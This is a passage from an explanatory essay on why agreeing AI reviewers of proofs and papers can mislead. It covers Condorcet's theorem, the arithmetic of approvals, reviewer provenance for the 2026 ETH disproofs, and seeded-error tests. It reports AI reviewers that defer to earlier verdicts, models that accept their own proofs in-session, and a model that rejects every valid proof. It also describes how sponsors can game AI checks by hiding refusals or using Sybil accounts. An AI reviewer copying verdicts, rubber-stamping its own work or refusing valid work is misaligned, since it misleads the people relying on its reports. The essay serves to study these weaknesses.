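# Correlated errors among AI reviewers of mathematical and scientific claims

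## What AI reviewers do and why their agreement can mislead

An AI reviewer is a language model, together with its prompt and tools, that judges a claim, such as that a proof holds or that the numbers in a paper add up. People and other kinds of programs also review claims, but language models now do a large share of the work. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real on inspection.

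Five out of five is a good record, but it covers only objections. A competent person can check an objection by looking at the part of the argument it identifies, whereas an approval identifies no particular part, so the reader has to redo the review or trust the reviewer.

The volume of claims pushes people to take more on trust. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems on a single day in October 2026. About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. A person or a model has to read the argument for any result without a certificate.

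Researchers can measure how many errors AI reviewers catch by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a test paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 of them in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve reviewing systems. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, and the best in machine learning caught 81.1%. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Claude Code, a coding agent, went from 28.8% to 61.0% on those papers when the researchers replaced the one-sentence request with detailed instructions and changed nothing else, so it makes sense to count the prompt and tools as part of the reviewer. These rates have probably risen, because developers have since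 released stronger models, but approval from a reviewer that misses a fifth of planted mistakes is not proof that a paper is free of errors.

### Three approvals of one theorem

In a hypothetical case, a mathematician posts a paper with a new theorem. Three AI reviewers read the proof and approve it, and the hosting site labels the paper "verified, three approvals out of three."

How much a reader's confidence should rise depends on information the label omits. All three reviewers may belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that descend from the same base model or training line. They may also have the same sponsor, the party that pays for, chooses, instructs or runs a reviewer. If the sponsor is the mathematician, he or she could have had ten reviewers read the proof and told the site about only three. The reader would also want to know each reviewer's false acceptance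 rate, the share of false claims that the reviewer accepts.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge, with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the process included exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT for verification, so OpenAI built and ran both the prover and a reviewer. After outside experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct and accepted that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong.

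The reviewers in the invented case could agree for three reasons. The theorem may be true, and each of them recognized a sound proof. They may share a mistake, so that the same gap looks like a routine step to all of them. Or one may have read another's review and gone along with it. Only the first kind of agreement is evidence for the theorem, because the other two would have appeared just the same if the theorem were false. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which is about models that select papers for literature reviews, calls high agreement between models ambiguous because the models may be reliable or may be making the same mistakes.

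AI reviewers have made the same mistake on real proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three ordinary AI checking pipelines on 21 proofs, ten of them invalid, and repeated the whole test three times. All three pipelines repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof, although a stricter procedure that examined proofs step by step caught the flaw. Repetition did not help the ordinary pipelines because most of their errors were not random slips that a second run would correct.

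Reviewers can make the same mistake without any contact between them. *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that at first used one model both to write proofs and to check them. The writing and checking ran in separate calls, so the checker never saw the writer's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws. The paper attributes this to reasoning tendencies that the two calls shared.

Copying is easier to prevent than shared mistakes, because a reviewer can copy a verdict only if it can see it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes a pilot in which later reviewers in a chain could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and did nothing but confirm them. Blind verdicts, which reviewers give before seeing any other review, prevent this copying but not shared mistakes. Song treats deferring to another reviewer and using the same model as different ways to lose independence,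 and warns that even a model from another developer may not make different errors.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The intuition that three approvals are better than one has a mathematical basis in Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters who answer a yes-or-no question, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the chance that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For example, when each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.1% with five.

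Everything here hangs on independence, and it is easy to misread what the word asks for. The verdicts of two good reviewers cannot be independent outright, since both follow the truth: on learning that one approved a proof, anyone should expect the other to approve it too. What has to hold is independence given whether the claim is true. Fix a false claim. If the first reviewer's approval of it makes the second reviewer's approval no more likely, and the same goes for true claims, the condition holds. In symbols, for reviewers A and B,

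P(A and B accept | false) = P(A accepts | false) × P(B accepts | false),

with a matching equation for true claims.

Keeping reviewers apart does not make them independent, though people often assume it does. The book chapter *Independence Revisited* calls independence the most misunderstood premise of the jury theorem, and argues that a lack of direct interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Common causes can also undermine independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared influences on how voters see a problem, and shared surroundings. For AI reviewers, the counterparts are the same misleading paragraph in the paper, overlapping training data, and the same prompt from the same sponsor. Any of these can sway several reviewers at once, usually in the same direction.

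The theorem still fails if we assume only that voters are independent once their common causes are also held fixed. According to the encyclopedia, some of the circumstances held fixed will be misleading, and in those the voters are more often wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other premise. Suppose that nine claims in ten are easy and every reviewer judges them correctly, while the tenth contains a gap that fools every reviewer. Each reviewer is right 90% of the time, and so is a panel of a hundred. In a later version of the theorem that covers such cases, the accuracy of a growing panel levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the common circumstances favor the truth. This applies to mathematics too, because a proof can mislead all its readers even though logic alone settles whether the conjecture is true.

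### Why the agreement rate does not measure dependence

A natural test for independence is to look at how often two reviewers agree. Unfortunately, accurate reviewers agree often whatever their relation to each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of items by chance alone. For yes-or-no verdicts, add the cases where both are wrong:

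0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

An agreement rate of 82% is therefore what complete independence looks like at this level of accuracy. At 50% accuracy, independence would give 50%.

The same agreement rate can also describe very different pairs of reviewers. Suppose two reviewers agree on 98% of claims. If each is right 99% of the time, we would expect that rate if their errors were independent. But if each is right 90% of the time, they make mostly the same errors. Each is wrong on 10% of claims and they differ on only 2%, so they must both be wrong on 9%, which is nine in ten of each reviewer's mistakes.

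This effect appears in Zubeldia and colleagues' data. Two of their systems caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. If the systems' results were independent, they would both catch or both miss about 75% of the errors, and the actual figure was barely higher. Someone who saw only the raw agreement might have thought the two systems were redundant, even though their results were nearly unrelated. The relevant measure is how far agreement on errors exceeds the level that accuracy alone would produce.

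### What one, two and three approvals are worth

Suppose that half of all submitted claims are false, and that each reviewer accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Before any review, the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones, which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. After one approval the odds are 9 to 1, which gives a confidence of 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

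If a second reviewer's verdict is independent of the first's, given whether the claim is true, its approval multiplies the odds by another 9. The odds become 81 to 1, which is a confidence of 81/82, or 98.8%.

If the second reviewer is a perfect copy of the first, it is certain to approve any claim the first approved, whether the claim is true or false. Its factor is therefore 1 / 1 = 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and confidence stays at 90%. Approvals from more copies would not change this.

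Counting claims gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 claims, 5,000 are true and 5,000 false:

| Who approves | True claims approved | False claims approved | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4,500 | 500 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4,050 | 50 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Three independent reviewers | 3,645 | 5 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Two or three perfect copies | 4,500 | 500 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

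The column of false claims shows that the benefit comes from fewer false agreements, in which two reviewers accept the same false claim. Independent reviewers falsely agree on 50 of the 5,000 false claims (1%), while copies do so on 500 (10%). For the theorem in the invented case, three approvals could thus mean a 1 in 730 chance of error if the reviewers are independent or a 1 in 10 chance if they are copies, and the label would be the same. Most real pairs presumably fall between these extremes, with errors that partly overlap.

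In ordinary practice, AI reviewers can come close to being perfect copies of each other. Gehrunger's Proofs and Prompts describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. If so, those papers have fewer errors, but the remaining ones are those the author's model missed, so a later approval from the same model is much weaker evidence than its general accuracy suggests.

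The example uses round numbers, and changing them can change the reader's confidence a lot. If only one claim in ten is true, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a single approval makes them even, or 50%. A second independent approval raises the reader's confidence to 90%, while a copy of the first leaves it at 50%.

False acceptance rates vary just as much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on automatic verifiers, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. Taken as rates, those figures make an approval worth a factor of about 2.5, so with half of the claims false, one approval gives 71% and even three independent ones give only 94%. Another verifier in the same synthesis accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. One approval from that verifier would give about 97%. (Anyone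 looking up such figures should check which way the terms run. *Checking the Checkers* counts an accepted wrong answer as a false positive, whereas the step-level study of research proofs counts an accepted invalid proof as a false negative.)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel of nine models from seven families with an ideal panel of independent voters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items where the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Each model alone was right roughly 68% of the time. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time, by Kohli's calculation. The models were right 90.9% of the time, so their unanimous verdicts were more reliable than a single model's, but a reader who treated them as nearly certain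 would have been wrong about one time in eleven. Judging everyday sentences is very different from refereeing a proof, however, and people themselves disagree about many of these items.

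## Finding out who built, chose and paid the reviewers

Kohli could work out how much evidence nine agreeing verdicts provided because Kohli had picked the nine models and knew the right answers. Someone who reads "verified, three approvals out of three" didn't pick the reviewers and doesn't know the right answers. Estimating how often the reviewers err together is of little use before knowing who they are, so the first step is to record who did what, and for whom, in each check behind the label.

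One line per check works better than one line per reviewer, because one model may do several different jobs on a paper and people will describe all of them as checking the proof. A useful line answers these questions:

- What exactly did the reviewer check, and in which version of the paper? "The proof" could mean the whole printed argument, one lemma, or only the translation into a formal language.
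- Which model gave the verdict, down to the version? A product name is not enough, since developers change the model behind it.
- Who developed the model? Two services with different names may both send the paper to one model family.
- What prompt and tools did the reviewer have?
- What did it read apart from the paper? Notes from the author count, and so do other reviews.
- Who chose the reviewer, and out of how many candidates?
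- Who paid?
- Who could have kept the result from coming out?

Human reviewers also get a line, with an employer in place of a developer and a note of any AI tools they used. Comparing the lines shows which checks share a developer, prompt or sponsor and so can all fail together. If an entry is missing, such as the models two reviewers ran on, the cautious assumption is that it was the same for both.

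### Who checked the disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true-or-false setting of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some fixed c > 0, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps, so the number of steps must grow exponentially with n.

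OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes both companies' algorithms, which count the satisfying settings in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n). That exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually drops below cn for every positive c. Both companies published a paper and a Lean proof, and outsiders began checking within a day, so this is a good case for filling in the record. We still need to find out who checked which step of the disproof.

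Lean checks whether a formal proof establishes its formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. People or models have to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether that theorem contradicts the hypothesis as textbooks define it, and whether the printed proof is sound.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's paper disclosing that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. Models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The notes accompanying the Lean files say that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and that Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a reader could check it. When the paper came out, Anthropic did not know of anyone who had checked it.

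For the steps of the Lean proof, the shared model hardly matters, because Lean would reject a bad step whoever had approved it. The comparison with the paper is different. A model that misread a definition when it wrote the formal version is likely to misread it again when it reviews the result, just as the first version of the QED system missed flaws in its own proofs. The risk is real, too: Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for another famous problem does not correspond to the printed proof. So Anthropic used AI reviewers from its own model family for the one link where Lean could not catch a shared mistake. (It also said so, which is more than most labels do.)

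OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slower running time than its paper gives, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. Popular AI (2026) pointed this out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* the day after the announcement, using OpenAI's own notes on what the Lean proof covers.

Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, because each exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, the paper's version gives 20 / 1,024, or about 0.02, at n = 2^(2^20), and the Lean version gives 400 / 1,024, or about 0.39. At n = 2^(2^40), the figures are about 0.00004 and 0.0015. But the label "Lean verified the theorem in OpenAI's paper" would be false, because Lean verified a weaker theorem.

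A reader comparing these theorems with the hypothesis also has to know which version is meant. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that disproving the original version requires an algorithm for every c > 0, possibly a different one for each c. A "uniform" version says that no single algorithm achieves an exponent that grows more slowly than n. One algorithm with either of OpenAI's bounds disproves both versions, so confusing them would not have caused an error here.

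Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, an outsider to OpenAI, read its formal statement almost at once. Szeider's note of October 27, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. The note does not judge the proof. According to Novaknown, OpenAI does not name anyone who checked that the statement matches the intended result.

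Szeider also calculated that the OpenAI algorithm with the better bound only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to start working, which rules out the simplest independent check, running the program to see whether it beats an ordinary one. Checking the result therefore depends on reading the proof and on Lean.

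Both companies left the same step informal. Their papers count the steps that something like an ordinary computer would take, but their Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, and neither company formalized the conversion between the two. Carlos Toledo, who replicates such proofs independently, flagged the gap on October 26 and on November 6 reported Lean checks that close it for both companies. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, also reports that outsiders closed the gap in early November, and that volunteers reran both Lean proofs under independent checkers. The two competing companies probably skipped the conversion because complexity theorists regard it as routine and formalizing it is tedious. This is slight evidence against treating different developers as independent, since such ordinary reasons can also lead reviewers to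 skip the same thing.

Toledo's records, as Novaknown summarizes them, are a good example of how to report a check. Toledo discloses that Claude agents wrote the connecting argument, that some of its steps are still in prose, and that the files Lean accepted are modified copies of the companies' files. A reviewing agent approved part of the work, and Toledo notes that this "is not human approval." The claim that the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem." Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, reports reading both companies' formal statements by hand, without comparing them with the papers.

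People have also started examining the printed proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organize groups to understand them. For this result, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that the three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement.

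Those terms are about as good as a sponsor can offer. OpenAI chose the first reviewer, but it has no contract that would let it block a negative verdict, and Impagliazzo and Paturi have no obvious motive to approve a disproof of their own conjecture without checking it carefully. They had not reached a verdict by the end of November, but were planning an online meeting before the end of the year. Their site, ethdiscussion.blog, opens with the warning that "our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

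A month without objections does not amount to approval. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks had been public for 14 months when Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired. A comment on one version of a preprint also may not apply to another. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's preprint to October 17, with a revision on October 25, and *Science* reports that the original was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

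Put together, the record at the end of November looked like this:

| Check | Who did it | AI models that helped | Who chose the reviewer | Who could withhold the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of both Lean proofs | Lean, which volunteers ran again | None needed | Each company, then volunteers | Nobody, since anyone can rerun the check |
| Anthropic's Lean proof against its printed proof | Other instances of the models that wrote it | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic |
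| OpenAI's formal statement against the intended result | Szeider | None reported | Own initiative | Szeider |
| Both formal statements, without the papers | Busnello | None reported | Own initiative | Busnello |
| Step from the theoretical machine to an ordinary computer | Toledo, with Lean | Claude | Own initiative | Toledo |
| The printed proofs | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams (no verdict yet) | None reported | OpenAI chose Williams, who brought in the others, all unpaid | The three reviewers |

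The reviewers' prompts are the biggest omission from the public account. The public knows that other instances of the same models reviewed Anthropic's proof, but not how many ran, what their instructions were, or whether any objected.

The column for AI models also shows why counting names can overstate the reviewers' independence. Toledo has no stated tie to Anthropic, yet Claude did much of the work. The same is true of Majdoddin (2026), *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, an outside analysis of how large an input must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats older ones. Under Majdoddin's direction, two Claude models searched for its proofs, wrote its scripts, drafted the text and checked it against the sources. Three parties without a common employer thus relied on one model family to work on a result from a model in that family. Majdoddin's figure of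 2^33858 clauses for one version of the algorithm agrees with a separate calculation by a researcher named Tulsyan, and Majdoddin's model also reproduces a figure of Szeider's exactly. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because it shows that several people understood the algorithm's cost in the same way, but it is not a check of the proof that the algorithm works.

Other apparent support did not involve checking the proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in October that the hypothesis was "toast", and in the same sentence, "I have not verified the proof myself." Brunner and colleagues take the disproof as given and work out which older results still hold. These are good signs of what experts believe, but their beliefs rest on the checks already in the table, so counting them as separate support would count the Lean check twice.

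Better support came in November. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page paper in which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass disprove the hypothesis with their own self-contained argument. A mistranslation in either company's Lean files would not affect that argument. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions, formalize sketches and comment on the manuscript, though they say the main ideas are theirs. They also knew the answer before they started, which makes people less likely to doubt a convenient step. Still, the proof is short enough for specialists to read in full, which removes much of the need to trust anyone's reviewers. The two companies' algorithms also differ. According to Majdoddin, a limit that applies to the whole class of methods containing Anthropic's does not apply to OpenAI's.

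### How one sponsor can mislead with different models

Suppose the mathematician from the earlier example, who had three approvals from possibly related models, now uses one reviewer from each of three developers. The three models may make different mistakes. But the mathematician still writes the prompts, picks the reviewers and decides what to publish, and any of these choices can undo the benefit of using different developers.

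Three reviewers prompted to take Lemma 4 as given will all approve a paper whose only error is in Lemma 4, and none of them will have made a mistake. The level of detail in the prompt also matters. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code caught about twice as many planted errors with detailed instructions as with a one-sentence request. Tone can do similar damage. If a gentle prompt ("please confirm that this argument is sound") led each of three models to accept 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, three approvals would multiply the odds that a claim is true by (0.95 / 0.40)³, or about 13, even if the models' errors were independent. With half of all claims false, the reader should then be 93% confident in the claim, compared with 99.9% at the acceptance rates of 90% and 10% used earlier.

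A sponsor who has worked with many reviewers will also know which ones are lenient. Of the two automatic verifiers mentioned earlier, an approval from the strict one multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by about 30, while an approval from the lenient one multiplies them by about 2.5. A lenient reviewer can be chosen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an author who keeps the reviewer that "gives the most constructive feedback" may be selecting for leniency.

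Unreported refusals do more damage than either, and here the arithmetic is exact. Let a sponsor show a false claim to 20 independent reviewers, each of which accepts a false claim 10% of the time. All 20 refuse with probability

0.9^20 = 12.2%,

so at least one approves with probability 87.8%, or about 88%. For three approvals, subtract the chances of exactly one and exactly two as well:

- exactly one approves: 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 = 27.0%
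- exactly two approve: 190 × 0.1² × 0.9^18 = 28.5%

(There are 190 pairs among 20 reviewers.) That leaves 100 − 12.2 − 27.0 − 28.5 = 32.3%, so nearly a third of the time the sponsor of a false claim can truthfully say that three independent reviewers approved it.

If each reviewer accepts true claims 90% of the time, a sponsor who asks 20 of them about a true claim is practically certain to get at least three approvals. For a false claim, the probability is 0.323, so the announcement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 3 (1 / 0.323). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of reviewers, assuming that half of all claims are false and that the sponsor announces three approvals whenever at least three reviewers approve.

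| Reviewers the sponsor asked | False claim gets at least one approval | False claim gets at least three | Confidence after "three approvals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 93% |
| 20 | 88% | 32% | 76% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 89% | 53% |

Once the sponsor has asked 20 or more reviewers, the three approvals are weaker evidence than one approval from a single reviewer the sponsor named in advance, which would give 90%. A sponsor who keeps asking until three have approved produces no evidence, because every claim eventually gets three approvals. A false claim takes longer, about 30 reviewers on average, compared with three or four for a true one.

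Usually the reader does not know how many reviewers the sponsor asked, which makes the announcement harder to interpret. If 3 and 20 seem equally likely, the announcement implies about an 84% chance that the claim is true. If the sponsor disclosed every result, the reader would not have to guess. The same three approvals alongside 17 refusals would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9³ / 9^17, leaving the reader almost certain that it is false.

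Diverse reviewers make it easier for a sponsor who hides refusals to get a false claim accepted. Twenty perfect copies of one reviewer would all accept or all refuse, so the sponsor would succeed only 10% of the time however many copies it asked. Twenty independent reviewers would give it twenty separate chances. Real models vary somewhat from run to run and from prompt to prompt, so even a sponsor using one model has some chance of getting a different verdict by asking again. Different model families are still needed to protect against shared mistakes, but only a full count of acceptances and refusals protects against selection.

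On a public platform, a sponsor may not need other reviewers, because one person can open several accounts, attach a differently named agent to each, and approve the same paper from all of them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in 2002 that, under realistic conditions, a system cannot stop one party from posing as many unless a central authority vouches for identities.

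Suppose five accounts approve a paper and the author secretly controls four of them. Starting from even odds that the paper is right, a reader who thinks the accounts are independent reviewers multiplies the odds by 9 for each approval and gets 59,049 to 1. But the author's accounts would have approved the paper whether it was right or wrong, so their approvals shouldn't change the odds, and the correct figure is 9 to 1. If the author controls all five, the reader learns nothing from the approvals. This is worse than a panel of copies, because a hundred copies of an honest reviewer still provide one honest review.

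In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after it uncovered a ring of as many as 130 suspect reviewer identities. Language models make such rings easier to run, because each account can now produce a long and distinctive report. An approval should therefore be traceable to whoever controls the account, and differences in style between two reviews are very weak evidence that different parties wrote them.

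### What is known about the effect of funding

Medicine has the best data on whether sponsors use these opportunities. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if half of independently funded studies favor a treatment, we would expect about 64% of industry-sponsored studies to favor it in their results and about 67% in their conclusions.

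The review also found that study quality mostly did not explain the difference. Industry studies did no worse on standard measures such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and they did somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A checklist for careless methods would therefore have missed the difference. The explanation may lie in choices made before and after the study itself, such as which rival treatment to compare with and which results to publish. Some of the difference could be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

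Selective publication, at least, is well documented. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the results published in journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency's figure was 51%. Unreported refusals distort the record in the same way, as the earlier table shows.

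Nobody knows how far these ratios apply to AI reviewers. A language model can write a review in minutes, whereas a drug trial takes years, so it is far easier to collect twenty AI reviews and publish only three. But readers can often repeat an AI review for a few dollars, which they can't do with a trial.

In AI, the best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had passed 2%. A footnote in an updated version of the FrontierMath paper then disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation. TechStory reported that six mathematicians who had contributed problems said they had not known that OpenAI had exclusive access to the data, and some doubted that they would have taken part if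 they had known.

In December, readers knew that OpenAI had taken the test and reported its score, but not that it had paid for the test and could see it. Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3 itself and got about 10%. That was a different version of the model, and the test setup also differed, so the lower figure does not show that OpenAI's was wrong. But readers could not tell whether it was, and disclosing OpenAI's funding and access early would have taken almost no effort.

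Sponsorship is a reason to ask for more information, but it doesn't prove error. The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows this, because in both cases the company that wanted the result ran most of the early checks, and the result is correct. Rejecting a proof because Anthropic's models reviewed it would be as silly as accepting it for that reason. A reader who learns that the sponsor chose the reviewers should ask how many it approached, what it told them and whether it could have kept a refusal quiet.

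The last of these depends on contracts, and in late 2026 both companies published terms for outsiders who work inside them. These outsiders evaluate model safety rather than the correctness of proofs, but the relationship is the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

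OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently within a scope each agrees with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". The three academics examining the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis have more freedom than these assessors because they signed no confidentiality agreement. But they work from public files, and nobody can inspect an unreleased model on those terms.

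A veto would do less harm here if the public knows who the evaluators are. If a company names one evaluator in advance and can suppress the report, a published approval is as informative as it would be without the veto, because readers will take a missing report as a bad sign. A veto becomes dangerous when outsiders don't know how many evaluators there were, because they can't tell whether any reports were suppressed. Both companies' announcements named evaluators, which matters at least as much as the wording on vetoes. Redactions and delays are harder to judge from outside. A redaction can remove the one detail that readers need to assess a finding, and a delay matters a great deal if the company releases the model in the meantime.

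METR also appears in both announcements. If METR's methods miss a certain kind of problem, two competing companies could each publish a favorable report from an independent evaluator without that problem being detected, even though the reports cover different models under different contracts.

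## Measuring how often two reviewers make the same mistake

Measuring how often two reviewers make the same mistake requires giving both of them claims already known to be true or false and counting the false ones that both accept. A record of who built, chose and paid the reviewers can show where they could fail together, but not how often they do. Two models from the same developer won't necessarily overlook the same things, and models may share blind spots even if rival developers built them.

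### Building the test

The claims should come from the field where the reviewers will work, because blind spots differ between fields. Zubeldia and colleagues planted citation errors in machine learning and astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the errors in the machine learning papers but only 18% of those in the astrophysics papers. They think the models have better knowledge of the machine learning literature, and that more of the errors in those papers were easy to spot from general knowledge.

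False claims can come from published corrections and retractions. *Tampered ML* (2026) mentions one such collection, SPOT. These mistakes are real, which is a big advantage, but a reviewer with web access may find the correction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a search cannot turn up a newly inserted error. Mathematical benchmarks are another source of false claims. In BrokenArXiv, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models are asked to prove results from papers that have been altered to make them false. The bogus proofs that some models write would make good test items for reviewers.

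Most large tests use seeded errors. Zubeldia and colleagues chose preprints posted after the training cutoff of every model they used. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three copies that each contained a citation error, a numerical error, a mathematical error and a general error, with severity ranging from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units cannot match. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a similar method on 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics, and validated each proposed error before inserting it. Reviewers must also not be able to spot an inserted error from clues such as a sudden change of style. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes avoiding such clues as one of the main difficulties of building its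 set of 713 errors.

It is easy to plant the wrong kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and found that the first version was far too easy for the models. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as changing it. All the systems missed the same seven errors in the final version, and each was a deletion, such as removing the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. For proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that reasoning errors and structural errors, such as unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments, made up nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that two AI verifiers missed. A test consisting of flipped signs would therefore leave out most of the errors that matter. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, which Litvak considers the benchmark's most important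 limitation, so reporting results for each type is safer than relying on one total.

The test also needs true claims. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs it checked. A reviewer that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, and so never shares a wrong acceptance with anyone. On false claims alone it would look perfect. (A published paper is not certain to be right, so the "true" half of the test needs some checking too.)

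Each verdict should be blind and come from a fresh session. *QED* describes models that tended to accept their own proofs when they checked them in the same session, because the reasoning was still in their context. No reviewer should see two versions of the same paper together, because comparing them would reveal the edit.

The organizer should record reasons as well as verdicts. If the seeded error is in Lemma 4 and a reviewer rejects the paper over an imaginary gap in Lemma 2, the verdict is correct, but the reviewer missed the error and might well accept the next paper that contains it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) reports fault detection separately from correct verdicts for this reason. Someone must then decide whether each review identified the seeded error. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different developers for this, and all three agreed on 93.5% of the decisions.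 They compared the results with a human's on only one paper, but matching a review to a known error is much easier than finding the error.

### How many false claims the test needs

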